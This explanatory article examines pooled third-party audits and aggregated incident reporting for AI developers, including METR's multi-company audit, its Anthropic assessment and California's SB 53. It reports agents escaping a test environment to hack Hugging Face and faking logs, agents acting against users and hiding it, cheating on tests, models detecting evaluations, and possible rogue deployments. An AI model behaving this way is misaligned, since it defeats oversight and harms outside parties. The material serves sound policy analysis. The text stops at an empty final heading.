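# Aggregated reporting and pooled third-party auditing of AI developers

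## What pooled auditing and aggregated reporting are

Pooled auditing and aggregated reporting are two ways of overseeing AI developers, the companies that train and release general-purpose AI models, by combining information from several of them. In a pooled audit, one outside body examines a group of developers under common terms and reports at least some of the results jointly. In aggregated reporting, an agency or other body collects reports from many developers, about incidents or about how people use their products, and publishes only totals, averages or general statements. Both methods are new. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has carried out a pooled audit of frontier developers, which build the most capable models. A California law, SB 53, requires frontier developers to report their most serious incidents to a state office, which is to publish anonymised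 summaries.

These arrangements exist because developers hold much of the evidence about their models' safety. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert working group wrote for the state, cites an index of developers' openness in 2024. The average score was 31% for how they reduce risks and 15% for their models' effects on the world once in use. Developers have reasons to keep some of this evidence private, so an intermediary collects company-level information in confidence, then decides what to pass on, to whom, and whether to name the company.

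### Audits, evaluations and incident reports

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as a measurement of some property of a model or of the organisation that runs it. It defines an audit as a qualified party's examination of an organisation's records, activities, technology and claims, done to assure others that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. Suppose a developer states that its model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. An evaluator might ask the model laboratory questions and score the answers. An auditor would also check whether those questions measured the right thing, whether customers use the same version of the model, and whether managers followed their own policy in response to the score. Outsiders cannot settle all of these questions, so the paper includes deep access to non-public information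 in its definition of a frontier AI audit.

Developers often use the term "third-party assessment", which is looser than "audit". *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, covers outsiders who check a developer's own tests, test its claims by different methods, or provide expertise or extra staff. A biologist whom a company hires to design a test is a third party in this sense but may never judge the company, so a "third-party assessment" in a developer's publication can involve much less than an audit.

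In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes incident reporting as formal notification within a set period after an incident, typically one way, from industry to an authority. The brief distinguishes this from voluntary information sharing, which may be informal and may happen before anything has gone wrong. An incident can be reported only if the developer or somebody else has noticed it, whereas an auditor can find a fault that the developer missed.

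What counts as an incident also varies. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) included any undesired or unexpected behaviour that causes or could cause harm. The reporting duty in Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act is narrower. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), only harm triggers it, so a company need not report that an attacker has taken control of its AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with some independence) unless harm of the listed kinds follows. Two agencies using different definitions could therefore publish quite different totals for the same companies in the same year.

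### One finding and its readers

Larkspur, an invented developer, uses AI agents to write its own software. A monitoring program is supposed to raise an alarm if an agent tampers with its activity logs. In March an engineer changes a setting and accidentally switches the program off. Nobody notices for 19 days, and a later search of the backups finds three attempts at tampering.

Larkspur's internal record contains all the details, including the model's name, the faulty setting, the engineer's name and the text of the three attempts. An auditor working under a confidentiality agreement reads the record, checks it against the backups and writes a private report, which covers only Larkspur and goes to the company, not the public. The information can then be passed on in several ways.

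In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose what information each recipient should get. Government would get the most, including details of how developers train and deploy their models. Other developers and independent experts would get information about risks, harms and safeguards, but no commercially sensitive details of how a company builds its models. Larkspur's rivals would therefore learn that one changed setting can silently disable a monitor, and how to check for it, but not how Larkspur trains its agents. Kolt and colleagues concede that the categories overlap, since a method for making a model behave safely is both a safeguard and a trade secret.

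Some AI developers already share safety information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement that member firms signed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The firms have since shared collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), among other things, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*.

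The public comes last, and what it reads depends on the level of disclosure. The Larkspur finding could appear in any of these forms:

- Attributed: "Larkspur's monitor for log tampering was off for 19 days in March. Its agents made three attempts in that time."
- Pseudonymised: "At Developer C, the monitor for log tampering was off for 19 days. The developer's agents made three attempts in that time."
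- Aggregated: "At two of the five developers, monitoring of internal agents lapsed for more than a week."

The pseudonymised version keeps nearly all the substance. If Developer C appears again ten pages later with poor record-keeping, a reader can connect the two findings and see a company with a wider problem, though enough such detail may also let the reader work out who Developer C is. The aggregated version loses that connection, along with the 19 days and the three attempts, but it is the only version that shows the fault is not unique to one company.

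Published documents often mix company-specific and aggregated reporting. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic by name with a comparatively detailed safety framework, but also criticizes companies' frameworks in general as weakly enforced. The Frontier Model Forum's report on assessments stays at the aggregated level when it describes approaches that "various FMF members" use or have considered.

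### Who sees what

The public and the regulator may receive different amounts of detail about the same finding. When the public reads only "two of the five developers", a regulator may have Larkspur's name, its dates and its logs, or it may have nothing beyond the published sentence. Combining what the public sees with what the regulator sees gives four arrangements.

| The public sees | The regulator sees | Example |
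|---|---|---|
| Named findings | Confidential company-level data as well | A company publishes a summary of its audit and a regulator gets the full report, as Brundage and colleagues propose |
| Named findings | Only what the public sees | A published scorecard, such as the Future of Life Institute's index |
| Totals or coded findings | Confidential company-level data as well | Incident summaries under SB 53 |
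| Totals or coded findings | Only what the public sees | An industry body's account of its members' practice, such as the Frontier Model Forum's |

Someone who reads only the published text cannot tell the last two rows apart. The same sentence about two developers out of five could come from an agency that has already ordered Larkspur to repair its monitor, or from a private auditor who has promised never to identify the two to anyone. The difference matters greatly for oversight, so anyone criticising or defending anonymity has to specify which row they mean.

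The table leaves out the intermediary, who normally knows the names in every row. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) points to secure multiparty computation, which is a partial exception. This family of cryptographic methods lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. An auditor could use it to check some claims without direct access to the sensitive data behind them.

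### Why intermediaries offer anonymity

In an April 2020 report on how AI developers could back their promises with evidence, Brundage and 58 co-authors suggested a way to share incidents anonymously. They noted that a company that discloses an incident suffers for it, mainly through bad publicity, while everyone who learns from it benefits. Under their proposal, a neutral third party would sign a non-disclosure agreement with each company, collect its incidents and remove identifying details. Researchers would then search a database of the results for patterns. The report proposed auditing separately, as a way to establish whether a developer's claims were accurate.

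A year later, Avin and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier report, brought the two ideas closer together in the journal *Science*. They described an early version of the pooled audit, in which an auditor gains access to restricted information and then either vouches for the company's claims or releases the information in anonymised or aggregated form. They gave competition law as another reason to use an intermediary. Rivals who share confidential plans with each other risk an antitrust case, and an independent auditor avoids some of that risk.

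Kolt and colleagues list four worries, including reputation, that discourage developers from sharing information. Anonymity helps with some of them more than others.

Aggregated reporting helps most with reputation. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) says that a company that reports an incident may become associated with building unsafe agents. Leaving out the company's name prevents most of that harm, as long as nobody guesses it.

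Hiding a developer's name usually doesn't protect its trade secrets, because the secret is in the content. If a report described Larkspur's training method, a competitor could copy it without knowing whose it was. Kolt and colleagues therefore address this worry by restricting what each recipient gets. Fear of exposing secrets can also stop reports altogether. *Beyond Predictable Paths* attributes under-reporting to worries about intellectual property, and gives the weak verification of the Biological Weapons Convention as its example.

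A review showing that a company knew of a possible harm and failed to respond may also help establish negligence in a later lawsuit, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). Leaving Larkspur's name out of a public summary makes it harder for a claimant to know there is evidence to look for, but a court may still be able to demand the private report. Kolt and colleagues instead propose a legal safe harbour, which would shield companies from liability arising from their participation. They also worry that a duty to disclose test results could lead some developers to test less rigorously.

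The remaining worry is that if Larkspur reports its lapse while four competitors with similar lapses keep quiet, customers will conclude that only Larkspur was careless. Avin and colleagues call this a classic collective action problem. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) defines such a problem as one in which all parties would be better off if they all cooperated, but each believes it would benefit from defecting.

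Suppose five developers each have one incident to share, and that sharing it benefits each of the other four by 1 and harms the developer that shares it by 3. If all five share, each gains 4 and loses 3, for a net gain of 1. A developer that stays silent while the others share gains 4 and loses nothing. Whatever the others do, each developer is better off by 3 if it stays silent, so all five stay silent and gain nothing.

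Suppose anonymity reduces what a company loses by contributing from 3 to 0.5. Staying silent is still better, but only by 0.5. That can change under a rule that Kolt and colleagues call reciprocity, in which only developers that contribute information receive any, so a silent company gets 0. With the original loss of 3, a company would gain from joining only if all four of the others joined too. With a loss of 0.5, it gains once one other company has joined. Anonymity alone therefore does not solve the problem in this example, but it makes a reciprocal scheme far easier to start.

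### The case for names

The objection to pooled reporting is that people cannot hold a company to account for a failure they cannot connect to it. Consumers who cannot tell how risky a system is cannot adjust what they are willing to pay for it, as Askell, Brundage and Hadfield point out, and they are less able to put pressure on companies that spend too little on safety. A hospital choosing among the five developers in the invented audit learns that two of them let their monitoring lapse, but not which two. It therefore cannot avoid them, and it may distrust the three whose monitors worked.

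The California working group argues more broadly that policy should often favour disclosure to the public, because citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to identify harm from a technology, especially where government has few resources. The group also expects verified public disclosure to start a race to the top, since everyone could see which company had fallen behind. Aggregated totals cannot have that effect because they don't show how each company is doing. Companies also get no individual credit for openness. Brundage and colleagues noted in 2020 that regular sharing can show, over time, that a particular organisation finds its incidents and admits to them, but an anonymous contributor builds no such record.

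If a regulator knows the names, it can at least make Larkspur fix the monitor, which answers part of the objection. But the regulator's knowledge does little to help an insurer set a premium or an injured person decide whom to sue. The public also cannot judge whether the regulator acted on what it knew.

Defenders of anonymity reply that named reports are no use if nobody files them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* itself gives them some support, citing low compliance even with mandatory reporting in other fields, such as reporting of vaccine reactions. It recommends that developers tell the public more about their safety practices and pre-release testing. For incidents, however, it allows confidential reports to government and suggests that agencies might share anonymised findings with other developers so they can learn from them.

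## How a pooled audit is carried out

No law currently requires AI developers to submit to outside evaluation, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), so a pooled audit begins with an auditor persuading several rival companies to give it access. The companies still have considerable influence after they agree, because they negotiate the scope, control access and often approve the text before publication. The main example so far is the exercise METR ran in 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

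### Scope and contracts

METR had tested models for developers for years, usually one model at a time. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement in which METR described its early work as informal pilots and said it did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments on access. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) set out a larger plan, in which METR would periodically assess the risk of each company losing control of its AI systems, then combine the company assessments into a public one for the whole industry.

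Under this plan, METR assesses a whole company rather than a single model. Developers usually publish a risk assessment when they release a model, but by then they may already be using a stronger one internally. METR's *Progress Report March–June 2026* (2026), written after the exercise, argued that periodic reviews of a whole company look much more promising for catching AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

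METR hired a law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), to help structure the exercise and negotiate the agreements. The firm's announcement does not list the terms of the agreements. Brundage and colleagues (2026) note that developers usually grant access through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an audit.

An audit's scope can be very narrow. After OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. Investigators limited to questions agreed in advance may answer them all correctly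 without being able to examine the most important issue.

The contract also has to cover what happens if a company leaves. Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer whose monitor was off for 19 days, is one of five companies in a pooled audit. It reads its draft private report, dislikes it and pulls out. If the contract allows unannounced withdrawal, the joint report covers only four companies, its totals look better than they should, and readers can't tell from it that a fifth company took part.

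Asking the auditor may not reveal whether a company has withdrawn. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) includes guidance against staff even confirming that they lack access to something, since this gives information away by exclusion. This sensibly protects an unreleased model, but it would also conceal a withdrawal. An auditor could solve this by publishing the list of participants at the start, or at least the number of companies that began and the number that finished.

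Even the published lists can be hard to interpret. METR's list of partners with which it has piloted frontier risk assessments includes Amazon as well as the four companies in the 2026 exercise. Amazon may have joined a separate pilot, but an outsider cannot tell by comparing the two lists.

### Access

The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used those models in their own work. An auditor that holds several competitors' secrets has to keep them strictly separate internally. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating a model can see its outputs. Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. This separation can't be complete in a pooled audit, because somebody has to compare the companies to write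 the joint report.

The auditor also becomes an attractive target. According to METR's *Updates*, in 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models, and attackers later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A more successful attack on a pooled auditor could expose several developers at once.

Companies can weaken an evaluation just by allowing too little time for it. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with a model before release. SecureBio, which had already reduced the scope of its assessment, got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. A pooled audit may face less time pressure because it does not have to finish before any particular product launch.

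### Common tests and company evidence

Pooling lets an auditor ask every company the same questions, much as bank regulators apply one scenario to many banks in a stress test. To judge what the companies' agents could do, METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges. One challenge was to hack METR's infrastructure, and another was to work out how to mimic sunlight. METR also asked the companies how they used agents internally, and it gave some weight to the absence of evidence. For instance, if agents could easily do a certain kind of damage, one would expect to find some cases of it.

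The public report also documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026). METR rated incidents for overreach, which is how far an agent had knowingly gone beyond what the user wanted, and for deceptiveness, which is what it had done to avoid detection. Some incidents came from public documents, some from agents cheating on METR's own tests, and others from private company reports. The privately reported incidents are much harder to compare across companies than test scores, because a developer that searches its records carefully will have more to report than one that barely looks.

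METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not hide a large one from a company that was actively investigating.

The auditor can establish that a rogue deployment could start somewhere in the group by finding one company with sufficiently capable and badly behaved agents. Showing that no company's agents could hide a large rogue deployment requires good evidence from all four companies. A company that withholds information or provides a weaker model than its best therefore weakens the reassuring conclusion more than the alarming one.

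The models may also distort the results. Evaluators told NPR they worry about models recognising a test and changing their behaviour to pass it. Running the same test at four companies does not prevent this if the models at all four recognise it.

### Private reports and clearance

METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies and one public report of more than 300 pages that summarised its findings across them. In a private report, an auditor can tell a developer exactly which setting failed and how to fix it, without telling anyone else how to exploit the fault. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors give the company a structured chance to correct factual errors but prevent it from influencing the conclusions. They also recommend sending the full report to the company's board and executives.

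Before a joint report is published, a developer may object to a total that includes its information, a problem that does not arise with a single-company report. Suppose the auditor wants to publish the sentence "At two of the five developers, monitoring of internal agents lapsed for more than a week." Larkspur is one of the two, and it says the lapse is confidential. If Larkspur may redact only details that identify it, the auditor can keep the sentence. If it may redact any information it provided, the auditor may have to write "at least one developer" or drop the sentence. A contract for a pooled audit therefore needs to specify who can redact totals as well as who can redact details about each developer.

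An auditor who has read the full text can at least tell the public whether the redactions matter. METR (2026) did this in its March review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had made five redactions and labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR pointed out that one of those four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It nonetheless judged that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. A pooled auditor could also comment on redactions, provided its comments did not identify the developer.

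### METR's assessment of Anthropic alone

In its next large assessment, METR named the company but published much less of its evidence. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but stressed that this number was very uncertain.

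METR had unusually deep access. Its list, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute (the computing power used to build a model), internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to provide relevant information.

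In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether the findings depended on the missing material. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (2026), uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's summary, mentions a table of the evidence METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

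The report also named the company but used codes for some models. Three unreleased systems appear as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), and METR understood that Anthropic used other names for them internally.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, worsening the risks. The worry is reasonable for a report on what speeds up AI research, but it is also convenient for a company with rivals, and under the agreement Anthropic alone decided how much to redact. METR acknowledged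 that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

The assessment still gave the public information it could not have got from Anthropic's own documents. METR read the public and private versions of a risk report that the company had issued in August, along with other internal data, and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as Scripps News reported. An auditor that people trust can therefore correct a company's account of itself without publishing the evidence.

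A developer's right to redact can be much more limited than this. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, under an arrangement separate from the November assessment. The six can publish without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* (2026). Anthropic can make only limited redactions, in areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of how it builds its models.

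### Three ways to organise audits

In METR's exercise, one auditor examined several developers. A developer can instead hire its own auditor, or the customers of one supplier can jointly audit that supplier.

| | One auditor, several developers | Each developer hires an auditor | Several customers, one supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The auditor proposes and each developer agrees | The developer | The customers |
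| Who pays | Donors, in METR's case | The developer | The customers |
| What readers can compare | One developer with another | Little, unless the auditors use the same tests | One supplier with its own promises |

The White House has encouraged the approach in which each developer hires its own auditor. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord that included a pledge to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator". They later agreed to hire one by 31 December 2026, according to *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026). There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Each company is also to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company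 aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

If six companies each hire a different auditor, the six reports will probably be hard to combine. One auditor might test a model for two weeks while another reviews paperwork, and both would count as an external audit. Separate auditing also costs more. Suppose designing a set of tests costs 10 units and running it at one company costs 2. A single auditor could cover all six companies for 22 units, whereas six auditors who each design their own tests would spend 72. But a flaw in the single auditor's tests would affect all six results, while six separate teams are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

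A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A bipartisan bill in the US House would make the Department of Commerce responsible for accreditation, according to a news story posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu.

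Evaluators can have business ties to the developers they assess. In September Anthropic announced that staff from Accenture, a consulting firm, would work inside the company as evaluators with employee-like access. Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

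METR runs on donations, does not accept money from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can presumably afford to turn down a bad contract. But it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies and needs their permission to see unreleased models. METR has disclosed that these benefits encourage it to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". A developer can still punish a critical auditor that takes no fee by not inviting it back.

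Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Pooling might shift some of that power away from them. Once three developers have agreed to the same terms, a fourth that refuses is under pressure to explain why. That pressure exists only if the public knows which developers were asked, and a developer can escape it by withdrawing without an announcement.

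European financial rules instead give the bargaining power to customers. Many banks depend on the same few cloud computing companies, so sending separate inspectors would be wasteful. The European Banking Authority's 2019 guidelines on outsourcing therefore allowed banks to organise pooled audits with other clients of the same supplier, and either carry them out themselves or appoint a third party. Each bank remained responsible for its own outsourcing. Under the guidelines, banks also should not rely indefinitely on certificates and audit reports provided by the supplier for critical functions.

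Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to EU financial firms since January 2025, a firm's contract with a supplier of computing services must give the firm and its supervisor rights of access, inspection and audit if the service supports a critical or important function. Rules made under the Act allow firms to exercise those rights through pooled audits. The supplier is not anonymous in a pooled audit, because every participating customer knows which company it is auditing.

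Banks or hospitals that rely on the same AI model could copy this arrangement. They would have a strong interest in an honest answer and would pay for the auditor themselves. But they would probably focus on the service they buy, while the risks METR studied come largely from models that developers use internally and have not sold.

### How much assurance an audit provides

Readers can't always tell from outside whether an audit mostly repeats what the company told the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how confident a reader can be in an audit's conclusions. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's claims and examines more of the organisation.

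- AAL-1 is the peak of current practice, as the paper judged it in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. At AAL-4 an auditor could rule out deception serious enough to affect the conclusions.

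Larkspur might tell an auditor that its monitor ran throughout March. An auditor at a low level might test the monitor in April, see that it works and accept Larkspur's claim about March. An auditor at a higher level would check the backups and settings for March and find the 19 missing days. At the top level, the auditor could also establish that Larkspur had not doctored the backups.

METR's four-company exercise has several features of AAL-2, including a focus on whole companies and the use of internal models. But it relied partly on incidents that the companies chose to report, so it was far from ruling out deception. The assurance level may also differ between participants in a pooled audit. If three developers open their records and the fourth only answers a questionnaire, a statement about all four is no more reliable than the questionnaire answers.

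Confidence in an audit's findings also declines with time. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should state the assumptions behind their conclusions, and that the conclusions should lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. METR expected larger and more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months of its report, so its reassuring finding from the spring may no longer hold for the same companies in winter.

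More access improves some kinds of audit more than others. Goyal and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model's internal activity each auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and its size, which they used as their measure of compute. They looked for combinations that gave equally good results. If 100 queries with little access work as well as 20 queries with a lot, an auditor can substitute one for the other.

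Substituting extra queries and compute for deeper access worked best in the fairness task, where the artificial auditor had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Those extra resources helped it more than deeper access did. The auditor did much worse without deeper access when it had to detect manipulation, where a developer passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Seeing the model's internal activity was decisive for detecting manipulation.

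In a third task, which used four large language models, the auditor had to spot lies. Seeing one internal layer of the model made a crucial difference, while more queries and compute helped modestly. When the auditor faced kinds of lies it had not seen in training, further access did not always help, but more compute did.

These were simulations, and the fairness and manipulation tasks used small models built for the purpose. The study also did not cover interviews, logs or internal documents, which supplied much of METR's evidence at Anthropic. The results still matter for the contracts that pooled auditors negotiate, because a developer that refuses to open up its model may offer thousands of extra queries instead. Those queries could be a reasonable substitute in a fairness audit, but they would be a poor one when the auditor needs to know whether the answers came from the model.

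## How incident reports are collected and summarised

How much an agency learns from incident reports depends on who has to report, which events count and how much information each report must include. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets rules for all three and requires an anonymised yearly summary of the reports.

### What California makes developers report

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report any "critical safety incident". The definition, which Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, reproduce, covers four kinds of event:

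- Somebody accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

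A catastrophic risk here means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that only the last kind of event can be reportable before anyone is harmed. If a thief copied the weights of a company's best model, the company would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt.

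The bill originally defined incidents much more broadly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the text as it stood that July, lists any unauthorised access to a model's weights as an incident, whether or not injury followed. Loss of control counted even if it damaged only property, and deception counted even if it did not point to a catastrophe.

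Agents at Larkspur, the invented developer, tried three times to tamper with their activity logs while the company's monitor was off. Under the July 2025 text, Larkspur would almost certainly have had to report this. Under the law as passed, it must first decide whether the attempts demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and its lawyers could reasonably conclude that they do not. The 19-day lapse in monitoring fits none of the four kinds of incident, because an engineer caused it by accident.

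The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents raised the same difficulty. In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena examined each part of the deception clause. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, but nobody outside the company knew at the time whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The attack happened during an evaluation, though not one designed to provoke an attack on a real company. Catastrophic risk was the hardest part to satisfy, since the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

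On 10 August an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Later that month METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, published their investigation, which found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This finding makes the case for deception much stronger but does not settle whether the attack demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe.

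Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often needs to investigate before it can tell whether an event involved deception or increased the danger to the public. Incident reports are meant to uncover that information, so it makes little sense to require it before a report is due. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields, or expose a security failure.

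Since the attack, even OpenAI has asked for a wider law. The company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The state published a broad set of recommendations for AI safety legislation on 18 November (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026). Any change in the law will almost certainly come too late for the first yearly summary, due on 1 January 2027.

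### From the report to the yearly summary

Suppose Larkspur decides to report. Its engineers find the three attempts in the backups on 2 April, and the law allows 15 days from discovery, so it has until 17 April. If it had found an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it would have had 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which might be the police rather than the Office of Emergency Services. Both periods start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that discovers it late because of poor monitoring can also report it later.

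Under the law, as reprinted by Counsel Stack, a legal database, a report need only include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. Larkspur's report could be a few sentences long and leave out how long the monitor was off, whether the same thing had happened before and what Larkspur had done to prevent a repeat. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to investigate and demand such details.

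The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that developers will file unreliable reports if the deadline assumes they have already found the root cause, which is a reason to keep the first report short. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem because a developer that learns more later may file an amended report. But amending is optional, so the office may never receive more than the few sentences in the first report.

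The office must review every report from a frontier developer. It or the attorney general may then send Larkspur's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity or national security. The law permits this sharing but does not require it, although CalMatters wrote that legislators and the governor "will" receive the reports. The reports are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist who suspects that Larkspur had an incident cannot use a records request to find out.

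The public instead gets the yearly summary, which the office must send to the legislature and the governor. The summary must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents the office has reviewed since the last summary. The office must leave out anything that would expose a developer's trade secrets, weaken its cybersecurity, or endanger the public or the country's security, as well as anything that federal or state law prohibits it from including.

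These exceptions give the office a lot of discretion. Larkspur might argue that any description of how its monitor failed would help an attacker. The office could accept that and report only that one incident involved deception, or it could describe the type of fault without the technical details. The requirement to aggregate may also rule out an anonymous list of individual incidents under codes such as "Developer C". The section on reporting sets no minimum number of companies or incidents for a published total.

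The total will also be harder to interpret than it looks:

- The summary covers incidents by when the office reviewed them, not by when they happened. If the office takes until January to review a December incident, it will appear a year later.
- Members of the public can report incidents too, but the office may choose whether to review those reports. The total could therefore rise or fall with the office's workload.
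- The office may designate federal reporting rules that are at least as strict, and a developer may then comply with those instead. The federal rules need not require a report to California, so the state's total could fall because a developer had switched to the federal route.

Large frontier developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law restricts access to these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the yearly summary does not include them. If Larkspur described the log tampering in its quarterly assessment without filing an incident report, the office would know about the attempts but the published total would not include them.

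California has published very little so far about how many reports it has received. Cal OES's page for submitting reports, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, gives no count. In August, the state's tracker of official reports, *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed a due date for the first summary but no filing. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

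A zero in the first summary could therefore mean that nothing serious happened, that serious events fell outside the definition, or that companies did not report them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on carrying out laws like SB 53, says California still needs to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

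The most informative number about a single company came from California's November lawsuit against OpenAI. In its complaint, the state said OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The attorney general had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. Readers can't judge that defence without comparable figures for the other developers, which an anonymised total would not provide.

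### New York and the European Union

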